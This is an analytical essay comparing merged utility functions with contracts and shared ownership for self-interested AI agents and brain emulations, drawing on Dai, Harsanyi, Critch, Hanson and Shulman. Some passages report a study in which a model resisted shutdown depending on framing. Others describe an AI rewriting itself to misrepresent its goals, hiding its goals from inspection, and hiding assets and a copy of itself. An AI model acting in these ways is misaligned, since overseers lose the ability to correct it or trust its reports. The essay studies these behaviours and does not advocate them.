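# Contracts and Shared Ownership as Alternatives to Merging Utility Functions

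## What merging means and why self-regarding agents may need something else

Agents with different goals can often do better by cooperating. They can stay separate and make deals, as people and companies do with contracts, shares and property rights. Or they can merge, which means handing everything they have to a single new agent that pursues an agreed mixture of their goals. People cannot strictly merge, but software agents perhaps could. Since the late 2000s, some writers on artificial intelligence have expected advanced AI systems to prefer merging, because it leaves no separate parties who could cheat each other. This expectation is less certain for agents that care specifically about their own survival, property and control. Such agents may have to use contracts, shares and property rights instead, in which case it matters how much stability they lose.

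### Goals that point at their owner

A utility function scores outcomes, so that an agent's choices can be described as seeking the highest expected score. If an agent's function counts paperclips, a world with a million paperclips scores above a world with ten, no matter who made them. Merging replaces several agents, or their goals, with one agent that maximises an agreed weighted sum of their utility functions. If the paperclip counter merges at equal weights with an agent that counts staples, the successor values one more paperclip as much as one more staple.

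A self-regarding (or indexical) goal refers to the agent itself, such as "that I survive" or "that I own this". Suppose someone makes an exact copy of a program whose only goal is to keep itself running, and the two copies share a computer that has room for only one. They are in conflict even though their code is identical, because each copy's goal is its own survival. Two copies of a program whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips would not be in conflict, since the number would be the same whichever copy got the computer.

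Skalse (2018) argues in *Two agents can have the same source code* that copies of an agent that wants to gain resources can have competing goals. In a comment on the post, Robert Miles explained that a program can contain the words "me" and "I", which refer to a different thing in each copy. So counting models isn't enough to tell how many sides a deal has. As Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs*, a cluster of AI copies may share all its goals or have competing ones.

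Miles's observation means that the builders must replace "I" with names before merging two identical programs that each aim at "the resources I control." Averaging the programs as written just gives the same program back, and a successor running it would seek resources for itself, which neither original aimed to do. Once the builders have named the copies, they can easily write the sum as some weight times the resources of copy 1, plus the remaining weight times the resources of copy 2. Selfish goals can therefore be written as a weighted sum, and the difficulty in merging them comes later.

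### Trade or merge

The case for merging goes back to *trade or merge?*, a short message by the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) on the SL4 mailing list, an early forum for discussing advanced AI. It begins with two ordinary corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and for enforcing their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other does not. If they merge into one company, they avoid some of these costs but take on more agency costs. Agency costs are the losses that arise when one agent acts for another with different goals, plus the cost of preventing those losses. The merged company's managers and staff still have their own aims, so the company has to monitor them for as long as it exists.

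Two AIs can also choose between trading and merging. Trading carries the same transaction costs for them as for the corporations. To merge under Dai's procedure, they build a third AI that tries to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The merged AI has no staff with private aims, so merging avoids the permanent agency cost. The two AIs need to check only once, while building the merged AI, that it will optimise the agreed function.

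Dai thought this check much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running. That is plausible, since both parties can watch a new system being built from scratch, but Dai makes the claim in a parenthesis without arguing for it, and much depends on it. The approach also suits some kinds of AI better than others. Arbel and colleagues describe the objectives of today's agents as emerging from pretraining, reinforcement learning, prompts and accumulated memories that no human fully controls or observes. Such an agent has no utility function to show the other party. Dai conceded that the argument may seem to treat every intelligence as an optimiser, a view Dai had criticised before, but replied that it need only apply to the goals that remain once an agent has satisfied its other kinds of goals.

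If the analysis holds, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton, one agent in charge of everything, as Dai concluded. Minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves could each adopt the same combined utility function, provided that someone, such as a trusted third party, verifies and enforces the change. That process might stop with two blocs left, because no third party would remain to vouch for either.

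A later post by Dai, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, used the argument against the economist Robin Hanson, who had hoped that robots would keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property. Dai replied that AIs that can merge have no reason to use laws among themselves. On this view, contracts and property between AIs are at best temporary.

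### What the successor takes over

The procedure depends on the transfer, which an agent can readily accept if it values its own running only as a means to its goals. Bostrom (2012) observed in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any agent with a goal that extends into the future has a reason to stay around and serve it. But software can switch bodies and make exact copies of itself, so the survival of one particular implementation need not matter much to it. Such an agent has reason to protect its goal, and if a successor will serve that goal better, handing over to the successor is a good plan.

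Bostrom contrasted this with human-like agents, which often seem to value their own survival as an end in itself. For them, the weighted sum can contain the right term and the transfer can still set that term to zero. Suppose an agent's goal is to control a certain computer. The successor, maximising the sum, might keep the old agent running undisturbed on that computer, but the agent would be there only at the successor's discretion. It would have lost the control it wanted when it signed over the machine. An agent that wants to own things has the same problem. Only an agent whose goal is already defined so that the successor's holdings count as its own avoids this problem.

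Other agents may be willing to merge but unable to. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* describes an AI whose designers ensured that humans can shut down or modify it and any successor it builds. This AI seemingly could not merge with one that lacks this property, or has it in a different form, because their joint successor would have to be both open to human correction and closed to it.

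Whether existing AI systems are self-regarding in this way seems to vary between models. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) put three models into a fictional economy where each instance earns credits, pays 10 credits of upkeep per round, and is shut down permanently if its balance falls below zero. The models chose between packages that paid different amounts to themselves and to another instance. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol valued the other instance's credits as highly as its own whether the prompt called that instance its "continuation" or a "fork", which was the only difference between the two descriptions. But when offered 10,000 extra credits for the other instance in return for its own shutdown, Sol often accepted if the other was called a continuation and almost never if it was called a fork.

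When the prompt told Sol that future partners would see its record, it became more generous with credits but no readier to be shut down. The Chinese model GLM 5.3 behaved in broadly similar ways. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, valued nearly every counterpart's credits as much as its own and let itself be discontinued so that others could go on. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' dispositions here are not very stable and that a change of framing can alter their behaviour dramatically. They expect developers to train more durable ones. The results are therefore weak evidence of what future agents will want, but they do suggest that training and wording can change where a model draws the line between itself and others. An agent trained to behave as Fable did might merge readily, while one that behaved as Sol did towards a fork would share its income but not give up its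 own existence.

### Agreeing on a deal and keeping it

Selfish agents can see value in binding themselves, particularly if asked early enough. A comment under Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* describes an egoist who is about to be copied. Afterwards, one copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, if the egoist thinks it is equally likely to find itself as either copy, it values the selfish choice at ½ × 1 = 0.5 and the generous choice at ½ × 2 = 1, so it wants the chooser to be generous. After the copying, the chooser is no more selfish than the original egoist was, but it now compares 1 unit for itself with 0 and takes the 1. The egoist therefore has a reason to commit to the generous choice in advance, and the chooser later has a reason to break that commitment.

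This is an enforcement problem, which is easy to confuse with a bargaining problem. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, separated the two for states, which also have no authority above them. In a bargaining problem, every party prefers any of several agreements to none, but the parties rank those agreements differently. They make offers, hold out and bluff about the least they would accept. The enforcement problem begins once they have agreed on terms, because each party may then gain by quietly breaking them.

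The problems of enforcement and bargaining also interact. States that expect to deal with each other for a long time can enforce agreements by threatening retaliation. For example, neither shoots down the other's spy satellites for fear of losing its own. But Fearon showed that the same long horizon gives each side a reason to bargain harder, since it will live with the terms for years, and this can delay agreement. Merging removes the need for enforcement between the original parties once the successor is in place, but they still have to bargain over the weights.

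We can state the enforcement problem precisely as a small game. Two agents, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A gets 1 more by defecting in either case, and the same is true for B, so two selfish agents both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

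A merged agent that controls both moves and weighs the two payoffs equally cooperates on both sides, because mutual cooperation totals 4, while one side exploiting the other totals 3 and mutual defection totals 2. Unequal weights also lead to cooperation if they are not too lopsided. With weight *w* on A's payoff and 1 − *w* on B's, mutual cooperation scores 2 and letting A exploit B scores 3*w*, so the merged agent lets A exploit B once *w* exceeds two thirds. B would then get 0 from the merger and could have had 1 by refusing it.

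Separate agents can reach the same payoff of 2 each if there is an enforcer, an outside party or mechanism that penalizes or prevents breaking an agreement. Since defecting gains an agent 1, any penalty above 1 is enough if it is certain to be applied.

Now let each agent also place a value *c* on keeping its own control, and let a contract cost each party *k* to run. Leaving aside the one-off cost of checking the successor, the options are worth:

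- no deal: 1 + *c*
- merger: 2
- enforced contract: 2 + *c* − *k*

The merger beats having no deal only if *c* is below 1. The contract beats having no deal if *k* is below 1, however large *c* is, and it beats the merger whenever *k* is smaller than *c*. For Dai's AIs, *c* is zero, so any loss from running a contract makes merging the better choice. An agent that cares a lot about its own control will not merge for a gain of this size, and only a contract can give it more than the 1 + *c* it gets with no deal.

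### Four tests of stability

The comparison makes contracts look better than they are in one respect, because it assumes that the enforcer never fails and that the contract covers every situation. Real arrangements differ mostly in how far they fall short of that. A full merger is the natural standard for judging them, but it relies entirely on a single check of the successor's goal. If the successor turns out to have the wrong goal, the original agents no longer own anything they could use to resist it. The arrangements can be compared by asking four questions.

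1. Does each party still gain by complying at every moment? A bare promise to cooperate in the game fails at once. Making it looks worthwhile, because 2 is better than 1, and so does breaking it, because 3 is better than 2. A merged agent has no other party to betray.

2. What happens in situations that nobody foresaw? The successor can apply its weighted sum to any outcome, including ones its builders never thought about. A contract that does not say what happens in every possible situation is called an incomplete contract, and where it is silent the parties are back to bargaining.

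3. What happens when relative power changes? Agents that have merged have already given up their separate assets, so neither can grow stronger than the other afterwards. Agents under a contract keep theirs. Fearon distinguishes bargaining over new gains from attempts to reopen an existing arrangement, where one party threatens to stop cooperating unless the others improve its terms. A party that has grown stronger since signing can make that threat more credibly.

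4. What does the arrangement cost to run? This is the *k* of the comparison above. It includes monitoring, settling disputes and paying the enforcer, as well as the deals that fall through because one side could not verify what the other told it. Parties that set up a joint firm also pay agency costs for as long as the firm lasts.

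## The full merger: one successor agent built to serve several

A full merger is stable only once the successor is in place, and the agents have to complete the merger first. The weighted sum that the successor follows also has weaknesses.

### Why a weighted sum

The main argument for a weighted sum comes from ethics. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived a way to rank outcomes for a whole society from the preferences of its members. The same theorem covers a merger if we put the successor in the place of society. It needs three assumptions:

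1. Each original agent satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four. The agent can compare any two prospects, and its ranking is transitive. If it prefers one prospect to another, mixing the same chance of some third prospect into both does not change that (independence). And no prospect is so good or so bad that even the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else (continuity).
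2. The successor satisfies the same axioms.
3. If every original agent finds one prospect at least as good as another, so does the successor. If one of them also finds it strictly better, the successor does too. This is the Pareto condition.

The successor's utility function must therefore be a weighted sum, *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ for two agents. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

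Two coin tosses show why the successor must add the agents' utilities. Suppose A and B each care only about getting their own prize. In the first toss, heads gives both agents their prizes and tails gives neither. In the second, heads gives only A a prize and tails gives only B one. Each agent has a half chance of its prize in either toss, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and by the Pareto condition the successor must be too. If the successor scores "neither" as 0, its score for "both" must then equal its score for "only A" plus its score for "only B". Where only A's result varies, the successor must rank prospects as A does, so its score there is A's utility times a constant, which is A's weight.

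The theorem shows that weights exist but doesn't determine them. The unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so we can multiply all of A's scores by ten, divide A's weight by ten and get the same successor. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until the parties agree on how to compare their scales. Harsanyi held that the weights could have an objective basis or rest on value judgments, depending on how much is known about the individuals. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being.

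Two AIs negotiating a merger have no particular reason to be impartial, so they will bargain, and the weights will reflect what each could do without a deal. An agent able to destroy half of what the other values can demand a larger weight for not doing so. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, notes that a machine serving one party alone can still be Pareto optimal, meaning that no change would help one party without hurting the other. The neglected party would never agree to that machine, so the weights also have to give each party at least its outside option, which is what it can get by leaving the agreement.

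### Building the successor

One simple plan for merging two AIs has four steps, each of which exposes somebody.

1. **Agree on a design.** A party with a secret advantage in a fight can ask for a larger weight, but proving the advantage may destroy it, because the other side can then prepare. The two could agree on a way to check the claim, with the other side committing in advance to a larger weight if the check succeeds. Even then, admitting that there is something to check gives information away. A weaker party can also bluff about its strength, or drag out the talks while it catches up.
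2. **Build the successor where both can watch.** Each party risks missing a flaw that the other has noticed or planted. If the two are far apart, at least one of them has to rely on some kind of inspector at the site.
3. **Transfer assets gradually.** Whoever transfers first could lose everything it has handed over if the other then backs out.
4. **Shut down the originals.** Each party would like to be the last one running, since it could then act with nobody to oppose it except the successor.

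The builders can remove most of the danger in the third step by programming the successor to follow the joint plan only if both A and B transfer their assets. If only A transfers, the successor acts exactly as A would, and if only B transfers, it acts exactly as B would. So if A goes first and B backs out, the successor still uses A's assets for A's goals, and A has lost little.

This protection works only if the successor can tell when a transfer is complete. Suppose B hands over nine tenths of its assets and hides the rest, along with a copy of itself. The successor believes the transfer is complete and starts serving B at the agreed weight, while the hidden copy spends the remaining tenth on B's goals alone. The fourth step has the same weakness, because an original that stays on can do a lot of harm if it has hidden assets, though little if it has none. A merger therefore removes the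 enforcement problem only if it is complete, and the parties have to make sure of that themselves.

### When both sides would rather toss a coin

Dai proposed mergers in "trade or merge?" Less than two months later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) identified two cases in which rational agents would refuse to merge.

In the first, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half the universe each.

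Suppose they build a successor that gives the two goals equal weight. It would have a 95% chance of reaching the paperclip target if it tried, and a 94% chance of reaching the staple target. It will always go for paperclips, because that target has the higher chance of success. If the staple AI knows these figures beforehand, it will refuse to merge. Changing the weights only moves the point at which the successor switches goals. At exactly that point it is indifferent between them, and nothing in the weighted sum makes it treat the two sides evenly.

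Each AI might accept a 50/50 chance that the successor will work for it. But an agent that maximises expected utility can never rate such a gamble above both of its possible outcomes, because the gamble's expected utility is an average of theirs. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational agent but agree to merge into an "irrational" one, and that we may need a broader definition of rationality for agents that represent groups.

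A simpler solution is to toss the coin before building the successor. On heads the AIs build a pure paperclip maximiser, and on tails a pure staple maximiser. With the figures above, the paperclip AI has a 47.5% chance of reaching its target and the staple AI has a 47% chance. Either successor is an ordinary expected utility maximiser. The coin need not be fair. An AI that would win a war 30% of the time should accept anything above a 30% chance of success.

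Both parties must give up control before the coin lands, because whoever loses the toss has a strong reason to back out. Critch's framework allows this, since the machine can draw a random number at or before its first action and use it to choose one policy permanently.

The coin matters most when the parties are dividing something that each values in direct proportion to its share. If A and B split a cake and each cares only about the amount it gets, a successor with unequal weights gives the whole cake to one of them, and a successor with equal weights rates every split the same. If extra cake matters less the more an agent already has, the weights determine a single split, so no coin is needed. For instance, if each agent's utility is the square root of its share, equal weights give each of them half, and a weight of two thirds for A gives A four fifths.

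### When the parties expect different things

A coin does not help with Dai's second case, in which the AIs disagree about the facts. They find a safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of $1 at 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Without a merger, each would try its own guess, which it expects to be worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance. It would value an attempt at 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than 2, so it would try neither. Both AIs can predict this, so they refuse to merge.

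Averaging the beliefs causes the problem. A successor could instead judge A's interests by A's beliefs and B's interests by B's. It could then try both combinations and give the contents to the party whose guess opened the safe. Each AI would again expect 2.7.

Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal machine has to work in roughly this way. The machine picks the policy that maximises *w*₁E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂E₂[*U*₂], where E₁ is the expectation according to the first party's beliefs and E₂ the expectation according to the second's. As observations come in, the weights on the parties' future prospects shift. Each party's new weight is proportional to its starting weight times the probability it gave to what the machine has observed:

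new weight of party *i* ∝ *w*ᵢ × P*ᵢ*(observations, given the machine's actions)

Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gave rain a probability of 0.8 while B gave it 0.2. If it rains, each party's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to rain, which yields 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for B. The new weights are 0.8 and 0.2 after scaling them to add up to 1. Suppose each party repeats its forecast for the second day. If it rains again, A's weight rises to about 0.94. If it is dry, the weights become equal again. Parties with identical beliefs always give the same probability to what happens, so their weights never change, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed sum.

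Rewarding good forecasting with more influence over goals works as a bet, and both parties expect to gain from it because each expects to be right. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake, 30 from all of it and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake on red and Bob the whole cake on green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. A robot with fixed weights cannot do this. It splits the cake if Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, and outside that range it favours the same person whatever the colour. If the weights start out equal and can shift, seeing red raises Alice's weight to 0.9, which is enough for her to get the whole cake.

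These gains exist only in the parties' expectations. If red and green are in fact equally likely, each party gets 15 on average from the bet, which is worse than splitting the cake. Critch's result also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she may do better to bargain for his information than bet against him.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind and tested it on a grid representing a frozen lake. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move failed 20% of the time. In a world where moves always worked, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves had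 multiplied the first party's weight relative to the second's by about six. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first party had given that no chance of happening, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover.

Desai and colleagues also simulated what the losing party would expect at each point. In the first run, its expected reward fell sharply once the agent turned. In the second, the losing party could see immediately that its goal would never be reached. They note that a losing party may be tempted to end the cooperation. In a full merger, the original agents have shut down, so neither can end it. But two countries or companies that jointly own an AI still exist, and the loser may try to switch it off or take it back. Pareto optimality is judged before the machine starts running, so it does not remove this temptation.

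### Fairness and false goals

Even with the right weights, a merged agent may treat one of its founders in a way that neither would have wanted. The successor maximizes a weighted sum of A's and B's utilities, with no separate concern for whether the two are doing about equally well. If A or B already valued fairness, the sum includes that. But if they only come to want fairness later, to protect against events they hadn't foreseen, the successor has no reason to add it, because doing so would lower the sum.

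One reply is that selfish agents may not want this protection. Suppose the successor has 100 units of flour, and a cake takes one unit for one party and two for the other. Before merging, each party thinks it is equally likely to be the one whose cakes take less flour. If the successor divides the flour equally, one party gets 50 cakes and the other gets 25, so each expects 37.5. If it gives all the flour to the party whose cakes take one unit, that party gets 100 cakes, so each expects 50. Parties that value cakes in proportion to their number should prefer the unequal plan, and parties that value each extra cake less than the last will tend to get a more even division from maximizing the sum of their utilities anyway.

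This reply works less well when the parties can't list the possibilities and agree on how likely they are. A successor built on a bad guess about the future might give one founder nothing forever while working exactly as designed. The parties could instead agree on a procedure, such as "I cut, you choose". The cutter does best by making the pieces equally valuable to itself, and the chooser does best by taking the piece it prefers, so neither needs to know or trust the other's utility function. But both parties have to stay around to take part, so they give up the complete merger.

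Parties can also lie about their goals to get better terms, because the weights and the sum depend on those goals. An AI might claim that it becomes extremely angry whenever it gets less than half the cake. Inspecting its code may not prevent this, because the AI can rewrite itself beforehand to make the claim true. When merging is easy, it has a reason to do so if it would gain more from the better terms than it would lose by changing its goals.

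The other side could look at how the AI was trained and how it behaved in the past, rather than rely on its current goals. A superintelligent AI might learn a good deal from such records. But the AI it is studying may be just as capable, and could use as much intelligence to hide its goals as the other uses to find them. Past behaviour is also hard to interpret, since a real change of goals can look much like better concealment.

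Easy merging could also push honest agents to change their goals. An agent with a short, explicit goal is easier to merge with than one whose goals are hard to separate from everything else it has learned. Similarly, companies combine more easily when both mainly aim to make money for their shareholders. If mergers bring a lot of power, agents with complicated goals may simplify those goals to join, before they understand what they are giving up. Few agents would welcome that, so they have a shared reason to agree on limits. But any such agreement would have to hold among agents that have not merged.

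## The emulation economy: Hanson's firms against Shulman's superorganisms

Robin Hanson, the economist Dai was arguing against, has worked out in detail how software minds might live together under contracts without merging. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that people can scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer. Such a model, called an emulation or em, starts out with the memories and habits of the person scanned. It presumably also has that person's wish to stay alive, which makes ems a good test case for agents that care about themselves. Carl Shulman had argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that selfish ems would lose out to groups of copies willing to die for a common cause.

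### A labour market in copies

Making another em takes only spare hardware. As long as an em earns more than its hardware costs to rent, somebody can profit by running another copy, and the extra copies push wages down. Once ems from roughly 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of the hardware and its utilities. Employers want copies of whoever does a job best, so the 1,000 most productive clans (a clan is all the em copies of one original human) earn most of the wages.

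Hanson also expects the economy to double every few weeks, mainly because factories could turn out workers as fast as they turn out machines. He bases this estimate on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods and on how growth sped up between past eras. A post on Econlib (2016) objected that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim and that Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence it requires. The arguments about cooperation would still hold if growth were much slower, since they depend mainly on cheap copying and low wages.

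Short-lived copies called spurs do most of the work. An em makes a spur at the start of the workday, and the spur ends or retires by the time the workday is over, often after a task that takes one subjective hour. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever they learn is lost. Hanson thinks ems would see a spur's end as a part of their life that they choose not to remember, rather than as death.

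### How clans and firms hold together

Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people trust their families or even their identical twins. The clan therefore raises money, answers for its members' liabilities and bargains over wages for all of them. In the comments on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson explained that the clan would pay to train and market its members and take a fraction of their wages in return. A member could make a copy to fill a job opening only if the copy would pay that fraction.

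The clan needs this rule to recover what it spends on training. Suppose it spends 1 million units training one member, and hardware costs each copy 1 unit a day. If each copy earns 1.5 units a day and hands over 0.5, the clan recovers its money after 2 million days of work, or two days with a million copies. If competition among the copies lowers their pay to 1 unit a day, each can still pay for its hardware but has nothing left to hand over to the clan.

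If a firm hires a thousand copies of John, they may care more about their clan's income than about the firm's. Hanson suggests that clans would buy shares in the firms that employ their members, and that this, along with the clans' reputations, would let each side trust the other. Suppose the Johns can earn their clan an extra 10 by gaming the firm's evaluations, at a total cost to the firm of 30. If the clan owns no shares, it gains 10, but if it owns half the firm, it also loses 15 through its shares and would prefer that its members work honestly.

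The clan breaks even in this example when it owns a third of the firm. At most two clans can each own more than a third of the same firm, so if a firm employs many clans, their shares will reduce the temptation without removing it, and the firm will also have to rely on reputation.

The loyalty that holds a clan together can also damage a firm. A John who manages other Johns may promote them over better candidates, and a John hired as an outside expert may judge another John's work too kindly. Hanson expects clan favouritism to harm ems more than family favouritism harms us, and thinks they would need strong rules against it. Coalitions of clans might also come to dominate the politics of firms and cities. Each time the coalitions shifted, the ems would again spend resources on lobbying and changing policy. A merged agent would avoid these recurring losses.

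### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related ems who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. It resembles a full merger because all its members serve the same goals. But its members have the same goals from the start, as copies of one mind, so nobody has to bargain over the weights in a merged utility function.

Shulman's main argument is that superorganisms would be more productive. People work much better when they are fresh than when they are tired, bored or distracted. A superorganism could save an em at its sharpest, run a copy for a short task, delete that copy and start a fresh one for the next task. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also train a million copies in different ways, use the best performers as the template for the next generation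 and delete the others. Selfish ems would try to escape either scheme.

Saved states also keep the group's goals from drifting. The group can test copies of one saved em exhaustively, put them through staged situations and inspect their software until it is confident of their loyalty. Experience might still change a copy's values, so the group replaces each copy after a short time with a fresh one from the same saved state.

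Shared goals would help with intellectual property too. Whoever pays to develop a better em needs to limit copying, because unlimited copying drives wages down to the cost of hardware and leaves little to pay for the research. Patents and copyrights could help, but pirates would have more to gain than they do today, since labour is a far larger part of business costs than any software. The members of a superorganism could limit copying voluntarily, without courts.

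The last advantage is in war. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other completely by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. If the attackers are selfish, each has a strong reason not to strike, because each faces a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could treat the loss as ordinary deletion and use the spoils to build new hardware. Growing back from a tenth of its former size takes a little over three doublings, or about ten weeks if each doubling takes three weeks.

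Ems might accept deletion for various reasons. Some might think they survive as long as a similar enough copy does. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Others might die for a cause, as soldiers do. Even an em that cares only about its own future copies has a reason to change them. An em that is about to become two copies, and cares equally about both, does best if each copy cares about the other as much as about itself. The egoist in the comment under Dai's post had the same reason to bind its future copies to be generous.

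Because wages would be close to the cost of hardware, a superorganism that was only modestly more productive could outbid everyone else for computers, and selfish ems could no longer afford to run. A country that banned superorganisms would risk falling behind one that allowed them.

In Shulman's account, copies within a superorganism cooperate through sacrifice, but different superorganisms would still have different goals, so they would need agreements and a way to monitor each other. Shulman proposes that they police treaties with joint inspection teams, made up of copies from each side and sealed inside an open-source program. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, so that they could not use codes, and would regularly be reset to a saved state, so that they could not take secrets back to their own side. Superorganisms might extend this system until they formed a singleton.

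### What contracts can do instead

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson grants that coordination can be very valuable but doubts that it requires shared values. He argues, as he had for robots in *Prefer Law to Values*, that ems can use property rights, contracts and trade to get most of the gains Shulman describes. Farmers have long faced starvation if they could not grow enough on their land, and this threat moved land to better farmers even though none of them wanted to sacrifice themselves. Ems have an extra advantage, because a copy can agree to the terms of its life before it exists. It would start with certain resources, on the understanding that its life ends when it can no longer pay to continue.

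Spurs are good evidence for Hanson because they already save a factor of two or three, which is a large part of the severalfold gain Shulman expects from free deletion. The war example is harder for Hanson, because there may be no court above two powers that can destroy each other. Selfish ems could keep backups far from any target, and Hanson thinks they could afford to save one every five minutes of their own experience. But backups only help ems that would count the restored copy as themselves.

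Hanson also argues in his reply that shared values take a lot of resources to maintain. Shulman's case is strongest if a mind's values are like a small file that can be installed everywhere with no extra effort. Hanson doubts that anyone can separate a large mind's values so neatly from the rest of it. When parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. Human organisations seem to fit this pattern, since teams and firms achieve much more loyalty than nations.

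Resetting every copy to a single saved state would prevent this drift, but it would also reduce innovation. Suppose one copy of an em spends years learning law while another spends years learning engineering. There may be no easy way to combine them into one mind that knows both. If the group must pick a single version, it may end up with one that is best on average but much worse at each job than a specialist. Shulman lets the group save a new state after a copy has learned something, so it could keep a lawyer and an engineer as separate templates. But it would then have to keep the same values in two minds with different histories, and Hanson was worried about the resources this would take.

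Hanson's argument about loyalty is less convincing. Evolution has long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so Hanson suspects that making them more loyal would reduce something else, such as mental agility. But the members of human teams have always had partly separate children and separate interests, which is enough to explain why evolution didn't make them more loyal. The cells of a body and the workers in an ant colony are far more self-sacrificing, and their reproductive interests overlap much more. Copies of one em might resemble the ants more than a human team.

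Hanson concedes that many workers trained from the same em would share values more easily and so coordinate somewhat better. His remaining disagreement with Shulman is about scale. Hanson thinks em organisations might be somewhat larger than ours, but sees no reason for them to grow until one covers a whole civilisation.

### Would an em keep a contract to die?

Hanson's comparison with farmers fits an em that cannot earn enough to pay for its hardware. A contract to shut down such an em is easy to enforce, because the owner of the hardware only has to stop running it. The clan's wage rule is much more demanding. Suppose an em needs 1 unit a day to run and has promised its clan never to work for less than 1.5. If the going wage falls to 1.2, the em could still earn enough to run, but its contract requires it to refuse the job and stop existing.

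In the comments on Overcoming Bias, one reader asked Hanson why anyone would sign such a contract, and what a signer would have to lose by breaking it. The original em may reasonably sign because the clan won't pay for the copy otherwise, and a chance at life on these terms may look better than none. It is much harder to explain what would stop the copy from breaking the contract. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a penalty slightly larger than the gain from defecting was enough. Here the em gains the rest of its life by defecting, and the clan has almost nothing worse to threaten it with. The reader wondered whether clans would pay to keep a defector running in order to torture it.

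A single defector could also ruin the clan's price, because an employer can make as many copies of that defector as the market will take. Hanson answered that clans without such contracts could not cover their fixed costs and would go bankrupt, leaving only the clans that had them. *Boost For Being Best*, the Overcoming Bias post under which this exchange took place, makes the same assumption. Hanson calculates there that the best person in the world at a task is over 3% more productive than the second best, so a clan that bargains as one could give each worker about 20 extra minutes of leisure a day. A clan whose members undercut each other would lose this margin.

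Hanson's answer explains what surviving clans must be like, but not how a clan prevents its members from leaving. Selection within the clan favours defectors, which keep the clan's training but owe nothing for it, and so can underbid every loyal member. If escape is easy, every clan has this problem, and probably nobody will pay for expensive training.

The contract looks more workable if the law punishes people who help an em break it. An escaped em needs a computer to run on and an employer to pay it, and both the computer's owner and the employer have property a court can take. Suppose wages are twice the cost of hardware, a figure the reader took from the book. An employer that runs an escaped copy at cost then saves half its wage bill. If the courts catch one such employer in ten, the fine must be more than ten times what the employer saved to deter the practice.

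Hanson's book describes tools that could raise the chance of catching them, including police spurs that search private records and report only violations of the law. But employers face the same temptation that led Shulman to doubt patents. Hanson also concedes that strong global limits on copying would require surveillance that is hard to manage. A clan's task is easier because it needs to find only its own copies, but it still has to look for them everywhere.

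Hanson argued that ems need property rights anyway, to stop other clans from stealing or enslaving them, and that applying those rights among copies of the same em would add little to the cost. This seems too optimistic. Keeping a clan's own member from getting out is probably harder than keeping a thief from breaking in, because the member is already inside and the data to be protected is, as the reader put it, "also a clever mind who is actively trying to escape."

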